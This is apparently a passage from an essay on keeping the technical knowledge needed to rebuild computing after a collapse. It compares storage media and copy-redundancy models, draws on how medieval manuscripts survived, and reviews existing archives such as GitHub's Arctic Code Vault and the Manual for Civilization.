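Magnetic tape is a plastic ribbon coated with magnetic particles in a glue-like binder. On some tapes the binder absorbs moisture, breaks down and becomes sticky, so the coating peels off or the tape jams the machine. Archivists used to expect tape to last 10 to 30 years. *Accelerated Aging of Polyester-Based Legacy Audio Magnetic Tape Stock* (2022) tested old sound recordings and found that tapes now in good condition are unlikely to become unplayable quickly at 20 to 25 °C, and that differences in manufacture seemed to matter more than storage conditions. Data tapes are thinner and store the signal far more densely, so these findings may not apply to them. The drive could be the greater problem, since modern drives generally read only their own generation of tape and at most one or two earlier ones.

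Hard disks usually fail mechanically, as bearings wear or heads touch the surface. In 2016 the Internet Archive's disks had been in service for an average of 779 days, and the oldest for 6.85 years, according to figures that Momméja quotes. The average partly reflects how fast the collection was growing. The reliability of ordinary disks beyond ten years is doubtful, according to a summary of a National Academies report in APTrust's *Exploring Trends in Archival Storage* (2025).

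Flash memory loses its charge over time, including in the old laptops that salvagers might find. The manufacturer SanDisk says that most solid-state drives last five to ten years, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Microsoft says its glass-based storage project now works with the same material*. At the 2026 Library of Congress meeting, Ethan Miller proposed using flash for archives, with a system that regularly reads and rewrites every cell. That could suit a company with a power supply, but the data would begin to fade once the power stopped.

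DNA stores data as the order of four kinds of chemical unit in a chain. Water breaks the chains, so they last best when dry and cold. In 2015 Robert Grass and colleagues in Zurich sealed DNA carrying 83 kilobytes inside tiny glass beads, heated it for a week at up to 70 °C and recovered the data without errors. They estimated that this was equivalent to 2,000 years in central Europe, but this is another forecast from a short hot test. Lauhoff and Shahidi judge DNA storage to be slow, expensive and still needing much development. In 2017 two researchers in New York paid $7,000 to have about two megabytes written as DNA.

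### A library of 100,000 pages

Instructions for making a 1970s chip, for the industries behind it, and for basic computing and networking might fill 100,000 pages, or about 200 thick books. The text would take 300 megabytes to store. Scanned pages, which keep the drawings, might take 10 gigabytes.

| Form | Amount | Volume | Rough cost of one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 50,000 A4 sheets, 250 kilograms | 310 litres | $5,000 |
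| Microfiche | 1,020 sheets of 98 pages | 3 litres | $5,000 to $10,000 |
| Ceramic | 60 to 125 tablets | 12 to 25 litres | $6,000 to $60,000 |
| Nickel | 8 disks | Half a litre | $200,000 at the 2008 price |
| Digital | 1 memory card | A fifth of a millilitre | $10, plus a computer to read it |

The paper figure is based on three cents a page for printing and $10 a volume for binding. The ceramic figure covers only the text and is based on tablets five millimetres thick, at a guessed price of $100 to $500 each. Writing the text alone in DNA would have cost about a million dollars at the 2017 price.

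The more densely a medium stores text, the more equipment people need to read it. Paper can be read with the naked eye. Microfilm holds about 100 times as much per litre as paper but requires a lens, and nickel holds several hundred times as much as paper but requires a good microscope. A litre of laser-written fused silica could hold more than 50 billion pages of text, but reading them would require an automated microscope, a computer and the right program.

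The extra density helps very little with a library of this size. On paper, the library fits in one large cupboard and costs less than a used car, so a town hall or a school could keep it. Density matters more for software and high-resolution drawings, which people need a computer to use anyway.

Survivors will also need to use the equipment they have to replace copies that wear out. A town with a hand press and a paper mill could reprint a book, and one that could make photographic plates might learn to copy microfilm. A potter could copy a few urgently needed pages onto clay by hand, at full size. A region could not copy data from one glass plate to another until it had lasers and computers, which the library was meant to help it rebuild.

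## Copies, locations and upkeep

A library printed on good paper could last 500 years, but a fire could destroy it in an afternoon. Extra copies reduce the risk of losing the records entirely. How much they help depends mainly on whether one event can destroy several copies and whether anyone replaces lost ones.

### Copies that nobody replaces

Suppose each site has a 20% chance of losing its copy in any given century, and nobody makes new copies. A single copy then has a 0.8^5, or 33%, chance of lasting five centuries and a 67% chance of being lost. If the sites fail independently, the chance of losing all n copies is 0.67^n, which falls below 1% with twelve copies.

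In practice, sites don't fail independently, because a single event can destroy many copies. Such a common-cause loss could be a war that reaches every site or a government order to burn the book. The last column of the table includes a 5% chance of one during the five centuries.

| Copies | Chance of losing all, if independent | With a 5% common-cause loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 69% |
| 4 | 20% | 24% |
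| 12 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 24 | 0.007% | 5.0% |

Going from 12 copies to 24 lowers the total risk by less than one percentage point. Keeping 12 copies but halving the common-cause risk lowers it from 5.8% to 3.3%. An archivist with 12 copies in one country should move some of them abroad before printing more. A mistake in the master copy, such as a wrong furnace temperature, is another common cause, because every copy printed from it will contain the same mistake.

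The 20% is only an illustration and may be optimistic. Medieval libraries probably lost 25 to 40% of their manuscripts per century. At those rates, an archivist would need 17 to 57 independent copies to keep the risk of total loss over five centuries to 1%.

### Copies that people replace

Replacing lost copies reduces the number needed. With four copies and the same 20% risk, the chance of losing all four in one century is 0.2^4, or 0.16%. If people restore the number to four at the end of each century, the risk of losing every copy over five centuries is 0.8%, about the same as for twelve copies that nobody looks after.

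Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) show in *Indefinite survival through backup copies* that replacing lost copies can't keep something in existence for ever if the number of copies is fixed. Even a tiny risk of losing them all recurs in every period, so over unlimited time the chance of survival falls to zero. The number of copies has to grow, but logarithmic growth over time is enough.

To see why, let μ be the chance of losing any one copy in a given period, and N(t) the number of copies in period t. The chance of getting through every period is

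P = (1 − μ^N(1)) × (1 − μ^N(2)) × (1 − μ^N(3)) × …

If there is always at least one copy and the risks μ^N(t) add up to a finite total, this product stays above zero. If N(t) is the logarithm of t to base a, then μ^N(t) equals t raised to the power log_a(μ). When a is between 1 and 1/μ, that power is below −1 and the sum is finite, as it is for 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …. When a is larger than 1/μ, the number of copies grows too slowly and the sum is infinite.

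An archive with a 20% risk per copy per century could have four copies in the first century, five in the second and third, six from the fourth to the seventh, and one more each time its age doubles. Each stage lasts twice as long as the one before but has a fifth of the risk per century, so it adds 0.4 times as much risk. The total risk of losing every copy is 0.0016 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + …), or about 0.27%. The archive would therefore have a better than 99.7% chance of lasting for ever. After a million years it would need 17 copies.

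The theorem assumes that people notice each loss and replace the lost copy from a surviving one much faster than further copies fail. A collapse would break that assumption. If the archive had four copies when upkeep stopped, it would have a 20% chance of losing all of them over the next five centuries. Planners should therefore keep enough copies to last through the longest period in which nobody might be able to make more, even if that number seems excessive in good times.

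Sandberg and Armstrong also give a formula for how fast people have to copy, but it appears to contain a mistake. They put the copying rate at log(n+1)/(μ log n), which approaches 1/μ as time passes. But μ is the share of copies lost, and people can copy only the share that survives, 1 − μ. The rate should be log(n+1)/((1−μ) log n), which approaches 1/(1−μ). With a 20% loss, four survivors have to become five, a rate of 1.25, whereas the published formula gives 5. With a 1% loss, the published formula gives 100, which would mean that safer copies need more copying. The theorem doesn't depend on this formula and still holds.

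The theorem can also allow for some copies failing together. If half an archive's copies are in one building and always fail together, they count as one, so the archive needs only six copies to be as safe as it would be with four independent ones. But Sandberg and Armstrong expect that in practice the main danger will be an event that affects every copy, or a fault in the system meant to find and replace lost copies. They accept that adding copies stops helping beyond a certain point, and suggest having several independent groups of people or machines do the replacing.

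### Finding the damage in time

Replacement only works if someone discovers the damage while a good copy still exists. Baker, Shah and colleagues, in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, distinguish visible faults, such as a disk that stops working, from latent faults, such as a file that has become unreadable without anyone noticing. With two copies, data is lost when the second fails before someone has repaired the first. The dangerous period therefore includes the time until someone finds the fault as well as the time it takes to fix it. When latent faults are the main problem, their model gives

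mean time to loss = α × ML² / (MDL + MRL)

ML is the mean time until a latent fault occurs, MDL is the mean time to detect it, and MRL is the mean time to repair it. The factor α is 1 if the copies fail independently and less than 1 if one fault makes another more likely.

Baker and colleagues apply the model to a pair of disks that each develop a latent fault every 280,000 hours (32 years) on average:

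| Upkeep | Mean time to loss | Chance of loss in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32 years | 79% |
| Three checks a year | 6,129 years | 0.8% |
| Three checks a year, related faults (α = 0.1) | 613 years | 7.8% |

These figures are rough because the first row counts any latent fault as fatal, although the other disk may still be good, and the second assumes that only one of the two disks can fail first. A calculation that tracks both disks with the same fault rates gives about 66% without checks and 2% with them, so checking is still a very large improvement.

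In the model, extra copies also help much less when faults are related. In a simplified version, where people find every fault immediately and replace a disk in 20 minutes, each extra independent copy multiplies the expected life by about 4.2 million. At the worst value of α that Baker and colleagues consider, each extra copy multiplies it by only ten. They recommend keeping copies on different equipment and software, in different locations and under different management. The British Library, for example, arranged its digital archive so that no single administrator could affect more than one copy. This limits the damage one person's mistake can do. Rosenthal (2010), in *Bit Preservation*, repeats a report that operators' mistakes caused three-quarters of the data losses at the San Diego Supercomputer Center over 20 years.

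Distance alone may not make two sites independent. When the attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed a data centre in New York, a second one across the river took over as planned. But staff couldn't reach it through the chaos in the streets, and eventually it could not keep running without them. An archive that relies on one travelling expert to maintain ten sites has the same weakness.

LOCKSS, short for "Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe", is a system from Stanford University that puts these ideas into practice for libraries. *What Could Go Wrong?* (Smithers, 2026) describes how CLOCKSS, an archive of scholarly publications, uses it. Computers in different places hold the same articles and regularly compare their copies. If one copy is damaged or incomplete, the system repairs it from the others. Because the comparison runs all the time, it finds faults even in articles that nobody has opened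 for years. *Achieving Digital Permanence* recommends much the same combination of separate sites, frequent audits and trust in whatever most copies agree on.

Even a poor society could do this with printed books, as long as it still had libraries and a postal service. Librarians could go through each book once a year, list any missing or illegible pages, and ask another library for replacements. Someone copying a page by hand might introduce an error, so a third library should check the new page against its own copy.

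### How medieval books survived

Medieval manuscripts show what happens to scattered copies over several centuries when nobody is managing them as an archive. Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2022), in *Forgotten Books*, studied heroic and chivalric fiction in six languages. They used a method that ecologists developed to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If a great many works survive in only one copy and few survive in two, there are probably many more that survive in none:

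works lost ≈ (works with one copy)² / (2 × works with two copies) = 326² / (2 × 143) ≈ 372

An estimated 1,170 works once existed, of which 799 (68%) survive. A related calculation puts the original number of manuscripts at about 40,600, of which 9% survive. A work was far more likely to survive than any one manuscript of it, so having several copies clearly helped.

Copying helped less than it could have, though. The estimates imply an average of 35 manuscripts per work. If every work had had 35 copies, each with an independent 9% chance of surviving, about 96% of works would still exist. Kestemont and colleagues point to the uneven spread of copies. French literature had many works with few copies, and only 54% of its works survive. Irish and Icelandic scribes spread their copies more evenly, and about 80% of their works survive. This suggests that a recovery library should not let demand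 decide what to print, because it might end up with thousands of copies of a volume on vegetables and two of the one on saltpetre, which a chipmaker needs to make nitric acid.

The 68% is an upper limit, because the method estimates the smallest number of lost works that fits the data. In *On the transmission of texts*, Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2026) simulated French chivalric literature over 250 years in which manuscripts were both copied and lost, followed by 250 years in which they were only lost. The second period resembles a collapse reasonably well. Depending on the scenario, 42 to 66% of works and 1.4 to 4.4% of manuscripts survived. The ecologists' method, applied to the simulated survivors, estimated that 87 to 90% of works had survived, up to twice the true figure.

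Works survived best in the scenario where scribes made most of the copies soon after the author finished. Camps and colleagues explain that a new work is in most danger while it has only a few copies. Each scenario has its own rates of copying and loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of early copying, but the explanation makes sense and supports one large first printing over a few copies a year. At their loss rates of 0.9 to 1.4% a year, half the remaining manuscripts would disappear every 50 to 77 years. They publish half-lives of 22 to 33 years, apparently because they used a base-10 logarithm where the formula needs a natural one.

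In 2005 the geologist John Cisne made a much more hopeful estimate, which has not held up well. He treated copies of textbooks by Bede, an eighth-century English monk, as a population with a constant death rate and a birth rate that fell as the number of copies approached a limit. His results suggested that two in seven ninth-century copies of the most popular book survive, and that most of the leading technical works in Latin probably do too. Declercq, in *Comment on "How Science Survived"*, replied that this would mean fewer than 300 copies of that book existed in the ninth century. Charlemagne's empire alone had about 880 cathedral and monastery libraries, and many owned more than one copy. Declercq also rejects the constant death rate, because most older manuscripts disappeared once their handwriting became unfamiliar. Kestemont and Karsdorp, in *Estimating the Loss of Medieval Literature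 with an Unseen Species Model*, call the criticism severe but well founded, and Declercq's count of libraries seems hard to answer.

Printing many copies did not prevent heavy losses either. According to Bibliopolis, presses in the Low Countries produced some 900,000 books before 1501, averaging about 400 copies per edition. Fewer than 2% of those books survive, and a third of the editions survive in a single copy.

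Many manuscripts disappeared because people had another use for the material. Parchment is strong, so bookbinders cut it into strips to stiffen the spines of newer books, and others made it into boxes, tailors' measures and wrapping for meat. Kestemont and Karsdorp estimate that binders recycled about 31% of all manuscripts of Dutch chivalric tales. A durable record faces the same risk if its material is useful and nobody nearby values the text, and after a collapse people would want nickel, copper and sheets of clear plastic.

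Translation seems to have given stories some protection against loss. In *Saved in translation?*, Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2026) found that stories that existed in both French and Dutch were less likely to be lost completely, since both versions had to disappear. Printing a recovery library in several languages would spread it among communities with different rulers and fortunes, and would let later readers use a language they know to decipher one they don't.

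### Is it worth paying for a thousand years?

David Rosenthal, who worked on both LOCKSS and Baker's model, thinks very durable media will save very little, mainly for economic reasons. Nearly all the costs of such an archive come at the start, but the people who benefit may live centuries later, and few organisations will fund that on any scale. Most records disappear because nobody could afford to keep them, so spending heavily to protect a few leaves less money for the rest. Rosenthal also argues that nobody can foresee all the problems of the next thousand years. It is more realistic to get records through the next few decades, when the dangers are fairly well understood, and leave later decades to people with better and cheaper equipment.

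Ordinary interest rates support the first argument. Suppose a printed library costs $5,000 and will need replacing in a hundred years. At 3% interest after inflation, $260 invested today would grow to about $5,000 by then, so a buyer should pay no more than $260 extra for paper that lasts a second century. Egyptian inscriptions illustrate the other argument. The stone lasted, but by about the fifth century nobody could read hieroglyphs, and scholars deciphered them only after the discovery of the Rosetta Stone in 1799. Successive generations of librarians who kept translating the texts would have kept their meaning from being lost.

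Maintained archives fail when the institutions that run them fail. Baker and colleagues list bankruptcy, changes of mission and gaps in funding as threats, and note that interrupted funding harms digital records far more than paper ones. They describe a large company that closed a research laboratory and sent its data on tape to another. Few people knew about the tapes, and by the time researchers wanted them, nobody could tell which tape held what. An institution with a 1% chance of closing in any year has a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting five centuries.

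Rosenthal's reasoning is sound for a society that continues, but a recovery archive is meant for use after a collapse. LOCKSS copes with the closure of one library because others keep running. In a collapse they could all stop at once, and their hard disks would fail within about a decade. The $260 would also be worthless, because the interest depends on continued economic growth.

Rosenthal writes that data is safer with more copies, more independence between them and more frequent checks, but that each becomes harder to afford as the data grows. For an even chance of keeping a petabyte (a million gigabytes) undamaged for a century, each bit would need a half-life of 8 × 10^17 years, about 60 million times the age of the universe. No affordable experiment could confirm that a system was that reliable. The text of a 100,000-page recovery library is about three million times smaller than a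 petabyte, and a million dollars would pay for 200 printed copies.

It therefore makes sense to treat a large digital collection as Rosenthal recommends and to print the small core. Reprinting the core every twenty or thirty years would combine the two approaches. Each edition could correct mistakes found in drills and update the language, and if the reprinting stopped, the paper of the latest edition would still last for centuries.

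### One hidden vault or many libraries

A remote vault protects its contents from fire, war and careless readers, but it is useful only if people can find it. In the early eleventh century, somebody walled up a cave full of manuscripts at Dunhuang, in western China. The manuscripts stayed in good condition for some 900 years, but nobody is known to have read them in that time. A caretaker discovered the cave by chance in 1900. The manuscripts were still valuable to historians, but a recovery manual sealed in the cave would have helped nobody until it was found.

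Suppose a vault has a 90% chance of surviving five centuries, and people who need it have a 20% chance of finding it in that time. It then has an 18% chance of being useful. Now suppose fifty ordinary libraries each have only a 5% chance of keeping a usable copy. If they fail independently, there is a 92% chance that at least one succeeds. Even with a 30% chance of an event that destroys all fifty copies, the figure is 65%. The vault could match that only if its chance of being found rose to 72%. All of these percentages are guesses, but they show that fifty very unreliable libraries can still do better than one sturdy vault. At $5,000 each, the fifty copies would cost $250,000, probably less than digging and equipping a vault.

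Kestemont and colleagues note that some medieval works may be missing only because nobody has catalogued the books that contain them. Works can also be lost when libraries discard books. Lienhard, of the University of Houston, describes passing a huge pile of bound journals on a campus loading dock, waiting to be recycled, and supposing that other libraries had the same volumes. That assumption is reasonable for one library, but if every library relies on the others, they could throw away the last copy. The hosts of a recovery library should agree to tell one another before disposing of their copies.

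Some libraries also look after their books much better than others. Declercq reports that more than 6,000 medieval books from some 500 British libraries are still identifiable, but that nearly half come from 14 libraries and more than 400 libraries account for ten books or fewer each. Nobody in the Middle Ages could have been sure which 14 to choose, so it is safer to keep copies with many kinds of host, such as schools, monasteries, town halls, farms and ships.

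A vault may attract looters because it looks as if it contains something valuable, and a gang that breaks in can take everything. A shelf of manuals attracts no thieves, but a 250-kilogram set of books would heat a house for about a week, and people might burn it in a hard winter. Copies in daily use are safer because their readers have a reason to defend them, but they wear out faster, so a library could keep a second set in a sealed box.

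Moving records to a hiding place can be a mistake. The State Archive of Naples, the subject of a chapter in *History in Flames*, lost many of its most valuable documents on 30 September 1943, when German soldiers burnt them at a country villa where staff had sent them to protect them from bombing. Archivists later reconstructed part of the medieval collection from transcripts, notes and photographs that scholars had made for their own use.

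A few hidden copies are still worth having because they could survive events that would destroy the public ones, such as a book-burning campaign or a fuel shortage. Every public copy should include a map to them. Looters could read the map too, so the hidden stores should contain only paper or ceramic, and the map should say so.

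## What existing archives hold and what they lack

Nobody has yet written a set of recovery records, though fifty libraries could each find room for one. Archivists built the existing collections for other reasons, mostly to preserve software, languages or a picture of their own time. A rebuilder would need to learn from them how to make the materials, chips, computer, software and network, and how to decode the archived data.

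### GitHub's Arctic Code Vault

GitHub, a website where programmers share code, copied every active public project on its site on 2 February 2020. The Norwegian company Piql wrote the resulting 21 terabytes to 186 reels of photographic film (GitHub later counted 188). GitHub (2020) reports that the reels reached the Arctic World Archive on 8 July. The archive is a chamber in a disused coal mine on Svalbard, about 1,000 kilometres north of mainland Europe. According to GitHub's *FAQ*, it lies 350 metres deep in permafrost and needs no electricity, and the tunnel slopes so that water runs out. The state company that maintains the mine closed Norway's last coal mine on Svalbard in 2025, so the archive now depends on a company that has lost its original business of coal mining.

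In 2022 GitHub enclosed the reels in a 1.4-tonne steel vault etched with AI-generated art. GitHub's *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed* says the vault was decorated because people centuries from now may not know or care what the reels are. The decoration might also persuade looters that the reels are valuable, though few are likely to reach somewhere as remote as Svalbard.

Someone with a working computer and a camera could recover a lot from the film. Every reel begins with a guide in five languages that a person can read through a lens, and GitHub's *Our Approach* promises instructions for decoding the square barcodes, the file formats and the characters. The guide may lack a worked example. A contributor asked GitHub to add pictures of example frames, and the request was still open about two years later.

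Reading the whole archive would take years. Each of the 188 reels has about 65,000 frames, so a person photographing one frame every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need 23 days per reel and nearly twelve years in total. A survivor would have to use the index to choose a few projects.

The archive is seriously flawed for anyone starting without a compiler, because GitHub kept only the latest version of each project's main code and may have left out large ready-to-run files. Live-bootstrap, the project that builds a modern compiler from a tiny seed, needs versions of GCC that were already years old in 2020. Some archived projects probably contain old versions of other people's programs, but survivors would have to search millions of projects to find the right ones. The reels would be much more useful to someone who still had a PC with a compiler on it. GitHub describes such a future,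 in which computers still work but their software has been lost, though it thinks the archive's value is more likely to be historical.

The 2020 snapshot also lacks projects that started later. One is Hacker Fab, whose members want to make a home-built version of every chip-making tool and publish their designs on GitHub. Another is Dusk OS, an operating system meant for the early years of a collapse. GitHub planned to consider a new snapshot every five years, so the first review was due in 2025, but its website still describes only the one from 2020. The online folder that GitHub (2020) set up for the guide and its reading list also shows little activity, with no changes between March 2024 and April 2025.

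### Duplicates in three libraries

The Bodleian Library in Oxford, the Bibliotheca Alexandrina in Egypt and Stanford University's libraries have film copies of a much smaller selection. GitHub's *Greatest Hits* puts each set at more than 17,000 projects, although another GitHub page gives 10,000 for the Bodleian's. Each set also contains 5,000 ordinary projects that GitHub picked at random for future historians.

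GitHub concedes that only a relatively small number of projects would have practical uses, and these sets are meant to contain them. It chose the projects by counting how many users had marked each one as a favourite and how many other programs relied on it. This is a good way to find what programmers needed in 2020, but survivors would need different things, such as the seed programs of stage0, from which someone can build up a compiler by hand. GitHub's method could easily leave out a project that small.

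GitHub also works with archives that update their copies at intervals ranging from days to years. It once hoped to store every active public project in glass, and Microsoft's Project Silica wrote 6,000 popular projects to glass as a trial, but that research ended in 2025.

### The Tech Tree

The Tech Tree, which GitHub deposited in the vault in 2022, is its attempt to explain the technology the code depends on. Most of it is books and other works that people can read without a computer. It also includes data dumps of Wikipedia's text in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi and Spanish, and of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. A reader would probably need a computer to use these dumps.

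In Arctic World Archive's *The GitHub Tech Tree*, Jon Evans, the founding director of GitHub's archive programme, says that almost everything in the first version of the Tech Tree already existed and that nobody wrote any of it for unknown readers in the distant future. He calls it "not so much a guide as a collection of resources". The selectors tried to balance theory with practice and to give at least an overview of every layer of technology that software depends on.

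In 2020 GitHub promised that its archive would include works on microprocessors, networking, electronics, semiconductors and pre-industrial technology. The public discussion of the list of works was mostly about software. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / github/archive-program issues and pull requests* shows sections such as "Networking and Connectivity" and "Modern Software Development". One entry is *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book on managing programmers. Contributors proposed *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs*, *Eloquent JavaScript*, *Programming Erlang*, the official book on the Rust language and two books on networking. None of the titles proposed there is about making chips or electronic parts.

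The closest is a manual for x86 processors, the kind in most PCs. A contributor proposed adding it, but the proposal was still open more than three years later, which suggests that the list had no such manual. Anyone entering a first program by hand would need one.

One reader complained in 2020 that the Tech Tree didn't contain enough information to rebuild civilisation after a collapse. The complaint was correct, though GitHub had claimed only that the Tech Tree might help people recreate computers. An overview of semiconductors can explain what a transistor is and why oxide grows on silicon. Making a transistor also requires knowing how to obtain the silicon, the acid and the light-sensitive coating, which modern authors usually expect readers to buy.

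Networking suits a reading list better because a protocol is mostly a set of written rules. The reels also contain working network programs that readers can compare with the books. Someone with two salvaged PCs, the right cable and the skill to read the code could probably work out how to connect them.

GitHub's descriptions of the three library sets mention only code, so the Tech Tree film may exist only on Svalbard. But the Tech Tree's list of works is public, and a library that already owns many of the books could shelve them together.

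A recovery library would take up little room in GitHub's vault. At one page per frame, 100,000 pages would fit on two reels, and people could read them with a lens. GitHub already has the film supplier, the mine and the translators it would need, but not the text.

### The Manual for Civilization

The Long Now Foundation's Manual for Civilization is closer in purpose to a recovery library. It is a collection of printed books at The Interval, the foundation's bar in San Francisco. The foundation started it in 2014 by asking which books people would want if they had to restart civilisation, and aimed for 3,500 volumes, the number that fit on the shelves. It reports 1,007 books on the shelves and about 1,400 approved titles, from more than 2,500 suggestions. Kelly, in *The Forever Book*, puts the collection at about 3,000 books, which may be closer to the target than to the actual number.

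Only one of the collection's four categories, "Mechanics of Civilization", consists of instructions. The others are long-term thinking, science fiction and the cultural canon. If the categories are equal in size, about 250 of the 1,007 books are practical. They cover subjects such as growing food, midwifery and forging tools, but the foundation doesn't list chip-making among them. People have also discussed David Gingery's books on making machine tools from scrap for projects of this kind. These would help a new workshop build its first lathe.

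The books are easy to find and read, but they are all in one building in an earthquake zone. The foundation planned to raise $100,000 to scan the collection with the Internet Archive, or under $30 a book for the full 3,500. Scanning would spread the text widely while computers still worked, but a second printed set in another country would be more useful to survivors.

Kelly asked the AI model Claude to choose 200 books for restarting civilisation and thought the result was one of the best such lists, but doubts that any list of books could be enough. Kelly argues that nobody could build a factory for AI chips from documents, because so much of the knowledge is unwritten and known only to experienced staff. This argument is strong for current chips but weaker for those of 1970.

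Kelly's essay also proposes a useful test for a recovery library. A "Forever Book" would explain how to make its own paper, ink, type and binding, and would pass only once a reader had used one copy to make another. Kelly is working on a first version that reprints century-old manuals, and notes that metal type is harder to make than paper or ink. None of the archives here has been tested this way. A printed library with good chapters on papermaking and type-founding might pass, but a film archive would also need instructions for making film.

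### The Rosetta Disk and Memory of Mankind

The Long Now Foundation's other archive, the nickel Rosetta Disk, covers more than 1,500 languages, according to Communications of the ACM. It contains nothing on making a transistor, but it might help a rebuilder several centuries from now who found an English chip manual after people had stopped reading English. A bilingual glossary of technical terms would be more useful, since general vocabulary lists rarely include "photoresist" or "boron".

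Several copies of the disk exist. The European Space Agency's Rosetta probe carried one to a comet, where it remains. Long Now Foundation's *The Interval Bottle Keep* also offers donors a pendant with a working copy of the archive. Pendants scattered among private homes may protect the archive better than one disk in a display case.

Memory of Mankind stores ceramic tablets in a salt mine at Hallstatt in Austria. Martin Kunze founded it in 2012, and it had more than 500 tablets by 2018. The contents include personal stories, recipes, newspaper editorials and descriptions of nuclear waste sites. A picture dictionary and other language aids should help later readers understand the text. Kunze doesn't regard it as a doomsday project, and most of the tablets would not help anyone build a computer.

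The archive's design also excludes survivors who have lost their technology, unless they live near Hallstatt and remember the place. Contributors receive a small ceramic disc that marks the location of the mine, but Kunze designed the disc so that only a society with roughly modern knowledge could interpret it. Further clues in the entrance tunnel are supposed to keep out a society that isn't ready. The salt is slowly closing the cavern, and the project has about 40 years to finish.

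A newer part of the project could be more useful. Mauthausen Memorial's *Memory of Mankind* describes a plan to choose the 1,000 most important books of the present from people's suggestions and put them on ceramic microfilm. If each book has half a million characters and a tablet holds 2.4 million, the collection would take about 200 tablets. Someone could suggest a chemistry handbook and a chip-making manual. Ceramic would suit these books because they might not be read for a very long time.

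### Libraries on the Moon

The Arch Mission Foundation, an American non-profit, wants to spread copies of human knowledge around the solar system. Its first library in space launched in 2018 aboard Elon Musk's Tesla and contained only Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, which are about preserving knowledge through a collapse.

The foundation has sent larger libraries towards the Moon, with mixed results:

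| Lander | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beresheet | April 2019 | Crashed on the Moon; the library may have survived |
| Peregrine | January 2024 | Leaked fuel, never reached the Moon and burned up over the Pacific |
| Odysseus | February 2024 | Landed but tipped over, with the library aboard |

The Beresheet library was a stack of 25 thin nickel layers. The first four held tiny images of about 60,000 pages, including textbooks, language guides and instructions for reading the digital layers underneath. The whole library contained about 30 million pages, including the English Wikipedia. A recovery archive could copy this arrangement by putting a readable introduction on top and dense data below.

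On the Moon, however, the library can't help anyone recover, because a society that could fetch it would already have far better computers than the ones it needed to rebuild. The foundation has given a similar reason for not making scientific data a priority: whoever finds its libraries will probably already have advanced technology. Putting the same nickel layers in ordinary libraries on Earth, each with a microscope, would be much more useful.

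### Old manuals and national microfilm

The Survivor Library is a website with thousands of scanned books, mostly from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. They cover subjects such as chemistry, metalworking, glass, telegraphs and early radio. Anyone can download them, so the number of copies is unknown and the collection could survive if the website disappeared. The scans can only be read on a computer, so a community would have to print the important books while it still had a printer.

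Old technical books are more useful to a chipmaker than their dates suggest. George Lunge's treatise on sulphuric acid, for example, describes the lead-chamber process in great detail, and a reader could follow it without a modern chemical industry. By the 1920s, good books also covered valves and telephone relays. A town with such books could make every part of a relay computer but would have no design for one, because relay computers were first built a decade or two later. A few hundred pages of circuit diagrams and programs would fill that gap.

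Germany's Barbarastollen, a tunnel near Freiburg in the Black Forest, holds more than a billion microfilm images in sealed steel drums. Since 1975 the government has used it to store copies of historically important documents, such as charters, treaties and building plans, while the originals stay in other archives. When Cologne's city archive collapsed into an underground railway excavation in 2009, copies of much of its older material were safe in the tunnel. The documents were chosen to protect German history, so a rebuilder would find almost nothing there about chips or networks. The same storage method would suit a technical collection just as well.

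The best example of a record about decoding is a time capsule in a bunker in the Swiss Alps. A European research project called Planets deposited it in 2010, with files in several formats and the instructions for reading them. The capsule contains little to decode apart from its own samples, but an archive with a large digital section could use the same approach.

### Archives that need a working internet

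The Internet Archive covers more of what a rebuilder needs than any of the vaults. It passed a trillion saved web pages in October 2025 and also has scanned books, old programs and computer manuals. It keeps at least two copies of most items, mainly in California, with partial copies in other countries. But it needs constant upkeep and a working website. A cyberattack in October 2024 took it offline for days, even though all its disks were still there.

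Software Heritage, a French non-profit, is the best source for the old programs that GitHub's vault lacks. It saves each project's full development history. It had more than 130 million projects in 2020, about 100 million of them from GitHub, and over 300 million by 2025. Other institutions mirror the collection. The versions of GCC that live-bootstrap needs should be in that history, but they would be stored only on hard disks.

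These archives are most valuable before a collapse. Today, an archivist could use Software Heritage to get the few hundred programs that live-bootstrap uses, check that they work, and put them on film with the printed seed. This would fix the worst fault in GitHub's collection without another snapshot of the whole site.

### Patents, textbooks and computer manuals

Some collections that weren't built for a collapse, such as patents, may be more useful than the famous vaults. In return for a temporary monopoly, inventors must describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to make it. Patents cover the Siemens reactor for making pure silicon, the early Kodak resist that Sam Zeloof tried to make, and Intel's arrangement of chips around the 4004 processor. These patents have all expired, so anyone may use the inventions.

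Patents make poor instruction manuals. The writer often claims a wide range of temperatures to stop competitors from getting around the patent, and may give only one or two examples. Patent law assumes a reader skilled in the field, and such readers might no longer exist. A patent can list a resist's ingredients without explaining how to remove the last trace of sodium. Searching for the right patents would also be very slow without a computer, so an archive should print the best few hundred rather than the whole collection.

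University libraries probably contain the best readable account of early chip-making. Andrew Grove's *Physics and Technology of Semiconductor Devices* (1967) explains oxidation and doping and includes charts for calculating them. Encyclopedias of chemical technology describe how factories made acids, gases and pure metals, and older editions often include simpler processes. Many libraries in many countries own such books, which people can read without equipment.

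Even if technical books survive, readers could have trouble finding them. In October 2023 criminals attacked the British Library's computers, and its main online catalogue didn't return until January 2024. The books were unharmed, but readers had no easy way to find many of them and couldn't order items from the automated store in Yorkshire. A library could guard against this cheaply by printing a list of its most important technical books with their shelf numbers.

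Records of computers themselves are surprisingly good. The volunteer site Bitsavers has scans of tens of thousands of documents, including circuit diagrams, repair manuals and instruction tables, and the Internet Archive has a copy of the collection. Intel released the circuit diagrams and mask drawings for its 4004 processor in 2006, so a rebuilt factory would not need to design its first processor from scratch.

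The Computer History Museum in California has a large collection of computer books, and volunteers there set out to produce an annotated list of the most significant ones. Such a list could save a recovery archivist months of work. The museum also owns about 1,300 notebooks by engineers at Fairchild Semiconductor. Notebooks record failed experiments as well as successful ones, so they may contain details that textbooks leave out.

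### The archives against a rebuilder's needs

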